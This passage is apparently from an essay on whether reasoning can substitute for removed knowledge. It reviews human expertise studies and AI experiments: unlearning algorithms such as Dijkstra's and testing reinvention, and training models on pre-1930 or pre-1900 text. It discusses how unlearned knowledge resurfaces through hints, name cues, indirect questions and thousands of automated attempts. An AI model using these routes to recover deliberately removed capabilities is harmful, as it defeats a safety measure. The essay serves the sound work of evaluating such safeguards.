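Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

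Their explanation was that a master recognises familiar groups of four or five pieces and so has only a few things to remember. Random boards contain few familiar groups, so most of the master's chess knowledge became useless while general memory stayed the same. This makes the experiment about as close as psychology gets to knowledge removal. But five seconds of looking at a board leaves little time to reason, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning could have made up for the missing knowledge.

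Later work with more players found that experts keep a small memory advantage even when the positions are random. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group remembered more of the random positions than the weakest. Players rated 400 points higher remembered about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one. Gobet and Simon attributed this mainly to knowledge rather than better general memory, because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and masters know more patterns.

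Knowledge can also outweigh differences in measured intelligence. Gaultney, Bjorklund and Schneider describe a 1989 experiment in which children heard or read a story about soccer. Third-grade soccer experts recalled more than fifth- and seventh-grade novices. Experts with low IQs did as well as experts with high IQs, and better than novices with high IQs.

A different pattern appeared when Hambrick and Engle (2002) played simulated radio broadcasts of baseball games to people aged from 18 to over 60 and tested what they remembered. Baseball knowledge and working memory both helped, and according to Hahn and Kellogg, knowledge helped most among people with high working memory capacity. If models behaved the same way, removing knowledge would protect more as they got stronger.

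Hahn and Kellogg couldn't reproduce that result with video. They showed 70 students parts of two World Series games and scored their spoken descriptions. Baseball knowledge explained 9% of the variation in scores, working memory explained about another 6%, and the two effects were additive. When the students also had to remember six-digit numbers while they talked, their average score fell from 11.2 to 10.1, and the drop was no smaller for those who knew more about baseball. But few of the students knew much about it. They averaged 16.5 out of 45 on the knowledge test, and Hahn and Kellogg suspect that a professional player's knowledge would make up for a poor working memory.

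### Experienced performers

The best-known evidence for ability comes from sight-reading, which is playing music from a score one has never seen. Meinz and Hambrick (2010), in *Deliberate Practice Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Explain Individual Differences*, tested 57 pianists. The pianists' practice ranged from 260 hours to more than 31,000, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychologists Defend The Importance Of General Abilities*. Practice explained 45% of the variance in performance, and working memory explained another 7.4%. Working memory helped about as much at every level of practice.

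These figures give a rough estimate of how much extra working memory would make up for less practice. Practice and working memory were almost uncorrelated, so the size of each effect is roughly the square root of its share of the variance, or 0.67 for practice and 0.27 for working memory. A pianist one standard deviation below average in practice would therefore need a working memory about 2.5 standard deviations above average, which fewer than one person in a hundred has, to sight-read as well as an average pianist in the study. This probably overstates how far ability can replace knowledge, because every pianist in the study could already read music, and someone who can't read music can't sight-read at all, however good their memory.

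Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, looked for every study that tested whether ability matters less among experts. Three found that it did, ten did not, and two were unclear. One of the three asked 67 people with widely varying experience to map the bedrock of an area from what they could see on the ground. Good spatial ability led to better maps only among people who knew less geology.

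The ten negative results are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the studies were tiny. In a simulated keyhole-surgery task, spatial ability had a correlation of 0.39 with skill among 48 less experienced surgeons and 0.02 among 45 more experienced ones. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Compensation would produce this pattern, but Hambrick and colleagues counted the result as negative because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

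A larger study, of 263 players of the board game Go, is harder to dismiss. Fluid intelligence correlated with choosing good moves at 0.21 among beginners, 0.33 among intermediate players, 0.27 among experts and 0.18 among professionals, which are too close together to show a trend. Within each group, fluid intelligence was almost unrelated to players' ranks. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that the move-choosing test presented unfamiliar positions, whereas skilled players can steer a real game towards familiar ones. If so, fluid intelligence mattered when players lacked stored knowledge of a position.

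A much larger data set covers 10,088 people in 31 American military jobs, whom examiners watched doing their work. Ability test scores correlated with performance at 0.34 in the first year and at about 0.2 after that. Hambrick and colleagues found that experience helped more able people slightly less, but the effect explained only 0.05% of the variance and they called it virtually nil. Experience itself also had a small effect, so the difference is a little larger in relative terms: by their coefficients, someone one standard deviation more able gained about 14% less from the same added experience. This slightly favours compensation, but at that rate the gap between more and less experienced people would still be most of its original size at the top of the human ability range.

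### What selection hides

Height hardly predicts who does best among professional basketball players, because nearly all short people dropped out before reaching that level. When a sample contains only a narrow range of some quality, that quality correlates less with performance, even if it matters just as much. This effect is called range restriction. Experts are usually a restricted sample, since people with little aptitude for a subject tend to give it up or fail to enter the field.

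Suppose ability and performance have a correlation *r* among everyone who might try a job, and that an employer hires the people with the most ability. If *s* is the spread of ability among those hired, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those hired is:

r × s / √(1 − r² + r² × s²)

Hiring the top half reduces the spread in ability to about 0.6 of its original value. A true correlation of 0.5 then appears as 0.33, and someone who studied only the employees would conclude that ability explained 11% of the variance when the real figure was 25%.

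Selection can even turn a correlation negative. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. In one group of elite young players, those with higher IQs tended to have lower ratings (a correlation of −0.51). A child with a lower IQ may well have got into such a group by practising more.

Across all the studies, fluid intelligence had a correlation of 0.24 with chess skill. Hambrick and colleagues report a later correction to the data, which put the correlation at 0.33 among unranked players and 0.10 among ranked ones. Range restriction could explain some of this drop, since the ranked players' ratings had a spread of 148 points, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole. But correcting for that difference raises 0.10 only to about 0.13. The range of the players' intelligence doesn't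 seem to have been restricted. In the five studies that reported IQ, the average was high, at 120.5, but the spread was about the same as in the general population.

The drop may be real, and if so it would favour compensation. But nearly all the ranked players were adults with skill measured by their ratings, while nearly all the unranked players were children with skill measured by a chess test. These studies therefore can't show whether skill, age or the type of test explains the drop.

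How much to correct for range restriction has become a major dispute in research on hiring. For over twenty years, the standard estimate of the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that such estimates were too high and lowered this one to 0.31.

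They argue that earlier reviewers took large corrections for range restriction from studies of job applicants and applied them to all the other studies as well. Researchers can measure range restriction directly by testing applicants and later checking how well those hired are doing. But most studies test people who already have the job, and the employer probably chose them some other way, such as by interview. If interview results correlate with the test at 0.5 or less, hiring by interview usually narrows the spread of test scores by less than 10%.

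Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Sackett and colleagues assumed the restriction was small without checking. Most of the data came from a US government test whose manual lists the spread of scores for every sample, and these spreads were clearly narrower than in the working population. Dismissals and promotions, among other things, also cause restriction. A newer analysis, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), applied Sackett's approach to the corrections to 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and arrived at 0.22.

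Ability explains between 5% and 26% of the differences in job performance, depending on the estimate. HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance* reports that, in the revised estimates, job knowledge tests predict performance better than ability tests do, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.31. That comparison understates the role of ability, because ability is part of the reason some people know more about their jobs.

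### Learning faster, doing better and doing without

The claim that ability matters can mean that ability speeds up learning, adds to what knowledge achieves, or replaces knowledge. The argument that removing knowledge protects less as reasoning improves rests mainly on the third meaning, which has the weakest evidence in humans.

The evidence that ability speeds learning is strong. Ability scores correlate at about 0.5 with performance in job training, although that estimate may also need lowering, and at 0.46 with job knowledge in one study of soldiers. The military data also fit this, since ability made the most difference in the first year, when people had the most to learn.

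Ability also seems to help performance beyond what knowledge contributes. The pianists are one example, and a study of 155 students who played poker found very similar numbers. Knowledge of the game explained about 36% of the variance in poker skills, and working memory explained another 7%. There was no sign that working memory mattered less to students who knew more. These are correlations, so some third factor could be partly responsible, but similar results have appeared in music, games and ordinary jobs.

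The most favourable evidence that reasoning can replace stored knowledge again comes from the military. Even after more than three years in the job, the soldiers with the lowest ability scores hadn't reached the level at which those with the highest scores had started. But the high scorers had been through training before they started, so they already had the basic knowledge. In the soccer experiment, by contrast, novices with high IQs couldn't match experts with low IQs.

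Neither result shows whether a strong reasoner could rebuild missing knowledge given enough time, because the children were remembering a story and the soldiers were doing routine work. A closer human comparison would be a very able chemist with a month to solve a problem in a branch of chemistry they had never studied. Most of this research instead compares experts with novices, who also lack the related knowledge that removal is supposed to leave in place.

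### The knowledge principle

Early AI researchers reached a similar conclusion about machines. In 1977 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum argued that the power of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist, comes from the knowledge it contains and not from its method of reasoning, an idea that became known as the knowledge principle. His colleagues at Stanford had built MYCIN, which recommended treatments for serious infections by applying several hundred rules taken from doctors. It reasoned simply, mostly by working backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it.

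MYCIN's developers later took out the medical rules and kept the rest as a separate program, EMYCIN, whose name is sometimes explained as "empty MYCIN". It couldn't diagnose anything until someone gave it new rules, for example about lung disease. Removing the rules worked completely because EMYCIN could only apply rules and had no way to invent them. The principle describes programs with weak reasoning, so we can't infer from it what happens when reasoning is strong.

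Large language models also read much faster than human experts, which affects how far these findings apply to them. Ability helps people most in learning, which takes them years, but a model can take in a textbook in minutes if someone supplies it. Documents and retraining are therefore a bigger threat to knowledge removal than the human evidence suggests, though fast reading doesn't help a model that has nothing to read.

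A model can also make thousands of attempts at a problem, whereas the pianists got one chance at each piece. Chess shows how much this can matter. Human masters consider no more moves than weaker players do, because their knowledge directs them to the good ones. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions a second. Its developers had also given it a lot of chess knowledge, but it made up for much of what it lacked by searching. Searching worked because the rules of chess let a program calculate exactly where each move leads.

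Outside such domains, a model is more limited than any human expert because it cannot act in the physical world. The people mapping bedrock could walk over and look at a rock when they did not know enough. A model depends on its user for any observations it needs, and for the tacit knowledge that comes from practice.

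## Experiments in which models reinvent removed algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made small language models unlearn well-known algorithms and tested whether they could reinvent them, in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* The models often reinvented the simple algorithms but never the hardest. The two models that reason at length before answering did far better than the one that doesn't. Robert Yang had already proposed the general idea for this kind of experiment in *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025).

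An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, such as sorting a list. It can be derived from logic alone, and a model can test its attempts by running them. Removing an algorithm should therefore protect less against a model that reasons well than removing almost any other kind of knowledge. Zhao and colleagues chose 20 algorithms and removed each one separately from the original model, so each unlearned model was missing only one.

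### Removing Dijkstra's algorithm

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from one place to every other place on a map. It records the length of the shortest route found so far to each place. At each step, it takes the unprocessed place closest to the start, treats its recorded distance as final, and checks whether going through it shortens the routes to its neighbours.

Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B (10 km), from A to C (5 km) and from C to B (2 km). Starting from A, Dijkstra's algorithm first picks C, the closest place, and treats its distance of 5 km as final. This is safe because any other route to C would have to start by going to B, which is already further away, and no road has a negative length. Going through C then shortens the route to B from 10 km to 7 km. The Bellman-Ford algorithm solves the same problem by rechecking every road repeatedly. With 1,000 places and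 roads between all of them, it may need about a billion checks, compared with a couple of million for Dijkstra's.

Zhao and colleagues removed the algorithm in two stages. They first trained the model to answer questions about it with some version of "I don't know". To get about 3,000 natural examples, they replaced the name "Dijkstra" with a random string, recorded the model's responses to the made-up name, and then put the real name back.

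The second stage was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its own outputs. The model wrote several answers to each of 40 to 60 questions. Some questions asked what Dijkstra's algorithm does, and others described the shortest-route problem and asked how to solve it. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave an answer 1 point if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training then made the model more likely to give answers that scored above the average for the same question. If all the answers to a question score 0, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them, which is why the first stage was necessary. The researchers also made the model begin each answer by claiming to remember the algorithm, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning to open with a refusal. About 20,000 ordinary maths and coding examples helped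 preserve the model's other abilities.

Each unlearned model then answered about 50 new questions. On average, 90–96% of the responses revealed nothing about the removed algorithm in either the reasoning or the answer. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the hardest to remove, the figure was 72–82%.

### From a task to a score

The recovery test gives the model a programming problem that the missing algorithm solves, without naming the algorithm. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the model must find the shortest distance from one point in a network to all the others, with a limit on how fast the running time may grow with the network's size. The model is also told to invent a new approach instead of adapting an existing one. Each problem has eight versions, and one version for Dijkstra's replaces the usual points and connections with altars and ley lines.

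The model can run code before it submits a program. If the program fails, a second copy of the unlearned model explains what went wrong without giving the solution, and the first copy tries again. A trial lasts up to 20 rounds.

A program passes if it gives the right output on every test within a time limit. Zhao and colleagues set the limit by timing a correct implementation and adding a tenth of a second. They also read every program that passed to check that it used the missing algorithm or an equivalent. The recovery rate is the share of 128 trials that succeed, and coverage is the share of the 20 algorithms that the model recovers at least once.

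Stating a speed requirement reveals to the model that a fast enough method exists. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had the same advantage because they knew that a bomb was possible.

### Three models without hints

Two of the three models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, are from Alibaba and have 4 billion parameters each. The Thinking model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct model doesn't. The third, Google's Gemma-4-12B, has 12 billion parameters and also reasons at length. The first two rows below are the study's averages over all 20 algorithms, and the next two are calculated from them.

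| | Qwen Thinking | Qwen Instruct | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model succeeds | 80.7% | 38.0% | 80.3% |
| Unlearned model succeeds | 30.1% | 6.6% | 35.2% |
| Protection gap | 50.6 points | 31.4 points | 45.1 points |
| Share of the original's score recovered | 37% | 17% | 44% |
| Algorithms recovered at least once | 10 | 6 | 11 |

The comparison between the two Qwen models comes closest to testing the effect of reasoning at a fixed model size. The Thinking model recovered the missing algorithm more than four times as often as the Instruct model, and it recovered over twice as large a share of what its original could do. Its protection gap was still wider because the Instruct model, like the weak model in the invented example at the start, could do less before the removal. Removal therefore protected less in the stronger reasoner when measured by the share recovered, but more when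 measured by the protection gap.

More than half of the Instruct model's average comes from one algorithm, Kadane's, which finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The model recovered Kadane's algorithm in 83% of trials, but recovered no other algorithm in more than 28%.

The Qwen models differ in more than how long they reason. They had different training after the initial phase, and the Thinking model is a much better programmer. In an earlier version of the study, which covered ten algorithms, the original Thinking model scored 55% on a coding test and the Instruct model scored 35%. The settings published with that version also list twice the learning rate for unlearning in the Instruct model, so each training step could change its weights more. The Instruct model's low reinvention score could therefore be partly due to weaker programming or damage from unlearning.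 A cleaner test would limit how long the Thinking model may reason and keep everything else the same.

Gemma is three times the size of the Thinking model, but the two were equally successful before unlearning. Afterwards Gemma did slightly better. This isn't much evidence for an effect of size, because unlearning also removed less from Gemma. After unlearning, 90% of Gemma's responses revealed nothing about the missing algorithm, compared with 96% of the Thinking model's.

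### Where recovery stops

All three models failed to reinvent nine of the 20 algorithms in every trial. Zhao and colleagues compared the results with difficulty ratings from Luogu, a Chinese competitive programming website that rates problems on eight levels. Averaging their results by level gives the following recovery rates.

| Luogu level | Algorithms | Recovered by at least one model | Qwen Thinking | Qwen Instruct | Gemma |
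|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 48% | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 52% | 3% | 67% |
| 4 to 7 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No rating | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Instruct model's success rate was almost zero by level 3. The other two did no worse at level 3 than at level 2, but failed completely from level 4 on. We'd expect a sudden drop like this if harder algorithms take a longer chain of steps, each of which can go wrong. But the ratings measure how hard it is to solve a problem, including writing the code, which isn't quite the same as how hard it was to invent the method.

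Boyer-Moore majority vote was the only easy algorithm that no model recovered. It finds the item that makes up more than half of a list, using almost no memory. It keeps one candidate and a counter, adds one when the next item matches the candidate and subtracts one when it doesn't, and picks a new candidate whenever the counter reaches zero. The code takes only a few lines, but it isn't obvious why it works.

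Gemma wrote a program that passed the majority test another way. It picked 64 items by a fixed rule that imitates random choice, and checked whether each one filled more than half of the list. Zhao and colleagues rejected the program because someone who knew the rule could design a list that defeats it. Rejecting it was right for a study of reinvention, but the program might be good enough for someone who only needs the task done. A test of whether models can rebuild a particular method can therefore underestimate how well they can do the task without that method.

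Strassen's algorithm, one of the unrated ones, multiplies two square grids of numbers. If you cut each grid into quarters, the ordinary method needs eight smaller multiplications, while Strassen's needs seven. The task's time limit is a formula containing the number seven, which is a fairly strong clue. No model recovered the algorithm without further hints. Only Gemma's failure could be due to unlearning, because neither Qwen model could solve the problem beforehand. On most of the other algorithms, the two models that reason at length succeeded before unlearning.

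If the trials are independent, zero successes in 128 rules out a true success rate above about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but success could still be possible at a lower rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would usually score zero in 128 trials, but would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000. Since a computer can check each program automatically, someone with enough computing power could run that many.

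### Two attempts at Dijkstra's algorithm

After unlearning, the Thinking model recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 55.5% of trials, the Instruct model in 8.6% and Gemma in 88.3%. Gemma did better than it had before unlearning.

In one successful trial, the Thinking model first considered two slower algorithms and wrote that it was giving up. Its first submission treated every road as the same length. Its second used Bellman-Ford and ran out of time, and the feedback explained why. In the fourth round, the model described Dijkstra's algorithm, writing that it could reach the required speed by scanning all the remaining places for the closest one instead of using a heap. A heap stores items so that the smallest is quick to find, and the best-known fast version of Dijkstra's uses one. The model had no obvious reason to rule out a heap unless it remembered something about that version, so this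 looks at least partly like recall.

In a failed trial, the same model reached the central idea in round 10 and rejected it. It considered processing places in order of their current distance, but attributed this to Prim's algorithm, a similar method for connecting every point in a network with the shortest total length. It kept returning to Bellman-Ford, and by round 20 it suspected that the problem's time limit was a mistake.

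The unlearning may have caused that rejection. The judge had instructions to withhold the reward from any answer that said Prim's algorithm or a heap could solve shortest-route problems. A correct description of Dijkstra's method also lost the reward, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. The training questions were about concepts, while the recovery test asks for code, so the effect might not carry over completely. Still, the procedure trained the model to avoid both recalling and deriving the algorithm, whereas a model that had never seen Dijkstra's algorithm would have no aversion to deriving it.

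### Hints and feedback

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the tests with two kinds of hint. A general hint gives the main idea in a sentence or two, and a step-by-step hint describes the whole method in words.

| Average recovery rate | Qwen Thinking | Qwen Instruct | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 30.1% | 6.6% | 35.2% |
| General hint | 38.8% | 13.3% | 40.5% |
| Step-by-step hint | 72.5% | 46.6% | 73.2% |

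With step-by-step hints, the Thinking model and Gemma each recovered all 20 algorithms at least once, and the Instruct model recovered 16. Given the same hints, the Instruct model did better after unlearning than before. The unlearned models could evidently still write the programs, and the main thing they lacked was the method.

Sometimes a model needed only the one idea in the general hint. The Instruct model never recovered Bellman-Ford unaided but succeeded in 84% of trials with that hint. The general hint for Dijkstra's, to take the closest unvisited place and update its neighbours, is nearly the whole algorithm, but it raised the Thinking model's rate only from 55.5% to 70.3%. This could be another sign that unlearning had made the model avoid the method. A general hint rarely helped with the hardest algorithms, and some stayed hard even with full instructions. No model managed Hierholzer's,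 which finds a tour that uses every road exactly once, in more than 19% of trials.

A step-by-step hint supplies the removed knowledge, so the last row measures how well a model follows a description and is weak evidence of whether it can rederive the algorithm. With the hint for Strassen's algorithm, which lists all seven multiplications, Gemma succeeded in 88% of trials, the Thinking model in 25% and the Instruct model in none.

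Feedback on failed programs also raised the Thinking model's recovery rate, but didn't lead it to any algorithm it couldn't already recover without feedback. The feedback kept the model exploring, whereas without it the models wrote less in each round, tried fewer ideas, and sometimes blamed the test for their failures. Zhao and colleagues call this "thought collapse".

In the earlier version of the study, which tested ten algorithms, the Thinking model recovered 9.5% without feedback, 21.8% with feedback from a copy of itself, and 34.8% with feedback from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. With the larger model's comments, it also recovered one more algorithm, Prim's, but only in 1.6% of trials. More rounds and better criticism seem to help a model finish a derivation that is already within its reach. A stronger starting model might help someone rebuild removed knowledge more than a better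 critic would.

### Leftover knowledge and damage

Some knowledge probably stayed in the weights, which would make the recovery rates too high as a measure of rederivation, but unlearning probably also damaged the model, which would make them too low.

The test for forgetting asked direct questions, which can miss much of what a model still knows. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods and also asked "multi-hop" questions, which require the model to combine several facts. In most of the models, these brought back removed knowledge more often than direct questions did. A programming problem that needs Dijkstra's algorithm also asks for it indirectly, so the models in the reinvention experiment may have known more than the 90–96% figures suggest.

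The training method has a related limitation. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same kind of reinforcement learning and proves that, under certain assumptions, each round of training cuts the chance of producing forbidden words by at least a fixed fraction. If *p*₀ is the chance at the start and *c* is that fraction, the chance after *T* rounds is at most:

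p₀ × (1 − c)^T

If each round cut the chance by 1%, at most 0.7% of the original chance would remain after 500 rounds. This limit shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. It also applies only to the model's output, not to the knowledge stored in it. *RULE* (2025), whose method Zhao and colleagues adapted, aims to teach a model which subjects to refuse, and describes the result as the model recognising some areas as off-limits.

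In the earlier version, Zhao and colleagues put the unlearned Thinking model through distillation, a further round of training on a model's own outputs that other researchers have used to make unlearning more durable. The model still recovered the same algorithms as before. This offers some reassurance, because if those recoveries had depended on fragile remnants of the removed knowledge, some of them should have disappeared, although sturdier remnants could have survived.

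The removal seems to have done little general damage. In the earlier version, the Thinking model's average score fell from 55% to 50% on a coding test and from 81% to 77% on a maths contest. The aversion to particular methods is harder to measure and may matter more, because a general test wouldn't detect it.

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on how well these models could invent the algorithms, since any leftover knowledge could only help. This assumes that unlearning only removes knowledge. If it also made the models less likely to derive the algorithms, a model that had never seen them might do better than these did.

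### Hiding only the name

In another test, which included two larger models, Zhao and colleagues left the weights unchanged but prevented each model from writing the words or word fragments that make up the algorithm's name. Across four models, the average success rate fell by 23.2 points, even though no knowledge had been removed. The table shows how many points each model lost.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
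|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.8 (4 billion parameters) | 17.9 (27 billion) |
| Gemma | 31.4 (12 billion) | 20.8 (31 billion) |

Average coverage across four models and 20 algorithms fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%, which means the models could solve 74 of the 80 combinations, down from 79. All five losses were in the two smaller models.

These results suggest that the models rely heavily on the name as a cue. Writing "Dijkstra" makes it easier for a model to recall what it has read about the algorithm, much as listing the kings of Nepal in order helped Gemini name the tenth. Blocking the name may also disrupt the text around it, so some of the fall could be a side effect.

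Hiding the algorithm's name lowered Gemma-4-12B's score by 31 points, and unlearning lowered it by 45. For the Qwen Thinking model, the drops were 23 and 51 points. Some of the apparent protection from unlearning may therefore come from breaking the link between a problem and the algorithm's name. A user could restore that link, or a model could work around its absence, without rediscovering the algorithm.

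In both families the larger model lost less, as the claim predicts. The Gemma pair is the better comparison because the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also belongs to a newer generation. But this test removed no knowledge, so it shows only that larger models depend less on one cue when they recall something, not whether they would be better at working out an algorithm that had been removed.

No one seems to have published a replication of the full unlearning experiment on larger models. This is a serious gap because the experiment's three models are far weaker than the best current ones, and its results depended so strongly on reasoning. The nearest substitute is *MetaMuse* (2025), which asked three larger models to invent new algorithms for deciding what to discard when a cache, a small, fast store of recently used data, is full. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3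 mostly proposed variations on well-known rules, such as discarding whatever has gone unused for longest. Making their output more random helped only slightly.

Those models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and they still knew the standard answers, which may have made them less likely to find new ones. A model that had lost the standard answers would have to look for others, so these models' lack of originality is weak evidence about what it would find.

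## Models that never saw the answer: historical training cutoffs and new discoveries

A model can't recall a discovery made after its training text ends. Researchers have therefore begun training models only on old text to see what the models can work out for themselves. This is a cleaner test than unlearning, which can leave knowledge in the weights and can also train a model to avoid rediscovering it, as may have happened with Dijkstra's algorithm. But the models trained only on old text are weak and have worked out very little so far. The best evidence about strong models comes from mathematical results they proved in 2026 that weren't in any training text.

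Asking a modern model to repeat an old discovery is a poor substitute for testing a model trained only on text from before the discovery, because the modern model has already read the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival explanations was a genuine reinterpretation of the existing theory. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, and the researchers made up the other two. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time when the researchers disguised them, where guessing would score 50%. It still got one disguised case right every time, Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's older theory. Either it could judge that case on its merits or it recognized the theories despite the disguise.

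### How later knowledge leaks in

Collections of old text usually contain some newer text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) mention misdated modern documents and old books with later introductions or footnotes. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that their model, TypewriterLM, contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to journals and other series that library records dated by their first year, which let later volumes pass the date filter. The software that turns scanned pages into text can also cause leaks. Modern AI systems make fewer reading errors than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts.

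One way to check for leaks is to measure how much later events surprise the model:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

A model that gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^−150 has a surprise of 1.5 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues measured the surprise of their model, talkie-1930, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after the 1930 cutoff, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found that a modern model's surprise stays roughly flat across the centuries.

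An average like this can hide individual leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked several historical models directly about 1,744 events. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of the later ones. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, its answers were correct for 0.9% of the later events.

Yet talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of the laws he signed. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters also contained information about his presidency, and the 13-billion version has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. A model can therefore pass a broad test for leaks and still contain information about major events after its training cutoff. This makes any claim of rediscovery hard to prove, because a single leaked passage could have supplied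 the idea.

Teaching a historical model to hold a conversation also risks giving it modern knowledge, since the usual training examples are modern. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but later used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to chat with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each training answer to use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the".

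### A programmer from 1930

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same design and amount of compute. Unlike a filtered model and its unfiltered twin, these two models differ in much more than the missing knowledge, because web pages cover other subjects in another style and contain no scanning errors. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did similarly well at understanding language and working with numbers.

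The test closest to rederivation was programming in Python, a language that dates from 1991. Levine and colleagues trained pairs of models at several sizes, one on old text and one on modern text. They showed each model a few randomly chosen Python functions, asked it to write a new one, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly and steadily with scale.

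All their correct programs were either simple one-line functions or small changes to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

The improvement with size fits the claim that stronger models are better at filling gaps in their knowledge, though performance started very low. It is weaker evidence that models can rederive missing knowledge, because the examples in the prompt showed them Python code. The way Python marks the start of a function is an arbitrary convention, like the Morse code for Q, so talkie could not have worked it out by reasoning alone.

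### Physics from 1900

Michael Hla took on a more ambitious task, training a 3.3-billion-parameter model called GPT-1900 to reproduce the reasoning that led physicists to quantum theory. He trained it first on 22 billion tokens of old text, then on physics texts and example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. According to his description of one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the prompts present evidence that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model has to reason through why the old physics fails. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later one did better.

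That score can't show that the model would have found the new physics unaided, because the prompts presented key observations, such as the photoelectric effect, as contradictions. Choosing those observations took hindsight, since physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations and didn't know which would overturn their theories. Explaining why a theory fails is also easier than inventing its replacement. Hla released the version of the model from the training step where its test score peaked, so 0.58 is probably slightly too high.

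Reinforcement learning can also give the model the answer. If there are 1,024 possible explanations and each reward rules out half of those remaining, ten rewards are enough to identify the right one. Real rewards provide much less information than that, but training uses a great many of them. If the rewards favour explanations that agree with modern physics, the model may learn the explanation from the person or program grading its answers. A fairer test would use phenomena quite unlike those in the training problems.

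Another problem is that later text can leak into the training data. Hla writes in the notes on a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900. The version that scored 0.58 seems to have started from that base, since the descriptions of both give 22 billion tokens.

Hla has also trained a related model, *GPT-1905*, on about 40 billion tokens. Its training text covers Max Planck's early work on radiation and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity. The model would have less left to discover, because Lorentz had published the central equations of special relativity in 1904, though he interpreted them differently from Einstein.

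### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein reached in 1915. Success would be much stronger evidence than a good score on prepared contradictions, as long as the prompt didn't point to the answer.

A 1911 cutoff still leaves the model with much of the raw material for general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had proposed that a person in a small closed room couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was rotating faster than Newton's theory could explain, by about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Einstein checked his theory against that figure, and a model could do the same without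 a new experiment. General relativity is therefore close to the best case for rederiving a theory about the physical world from text alone.

Talkie's training text would be a poor basis for the test even with an earlier cutoff, because it is almost entirely in English and Einstein published these papers in German.

### Too little old text

Existing historical models are far too weak to rediscover general relativity. Luo and colleagues compared several of them with two modern models on school science questions and on choosing how an everyday scene continues. Guessing would score about 25%.

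| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Harder science questions | Everyday scenes | Everyday scenes in older English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 24% | 32% | 36% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 28% | 36% | 40% |
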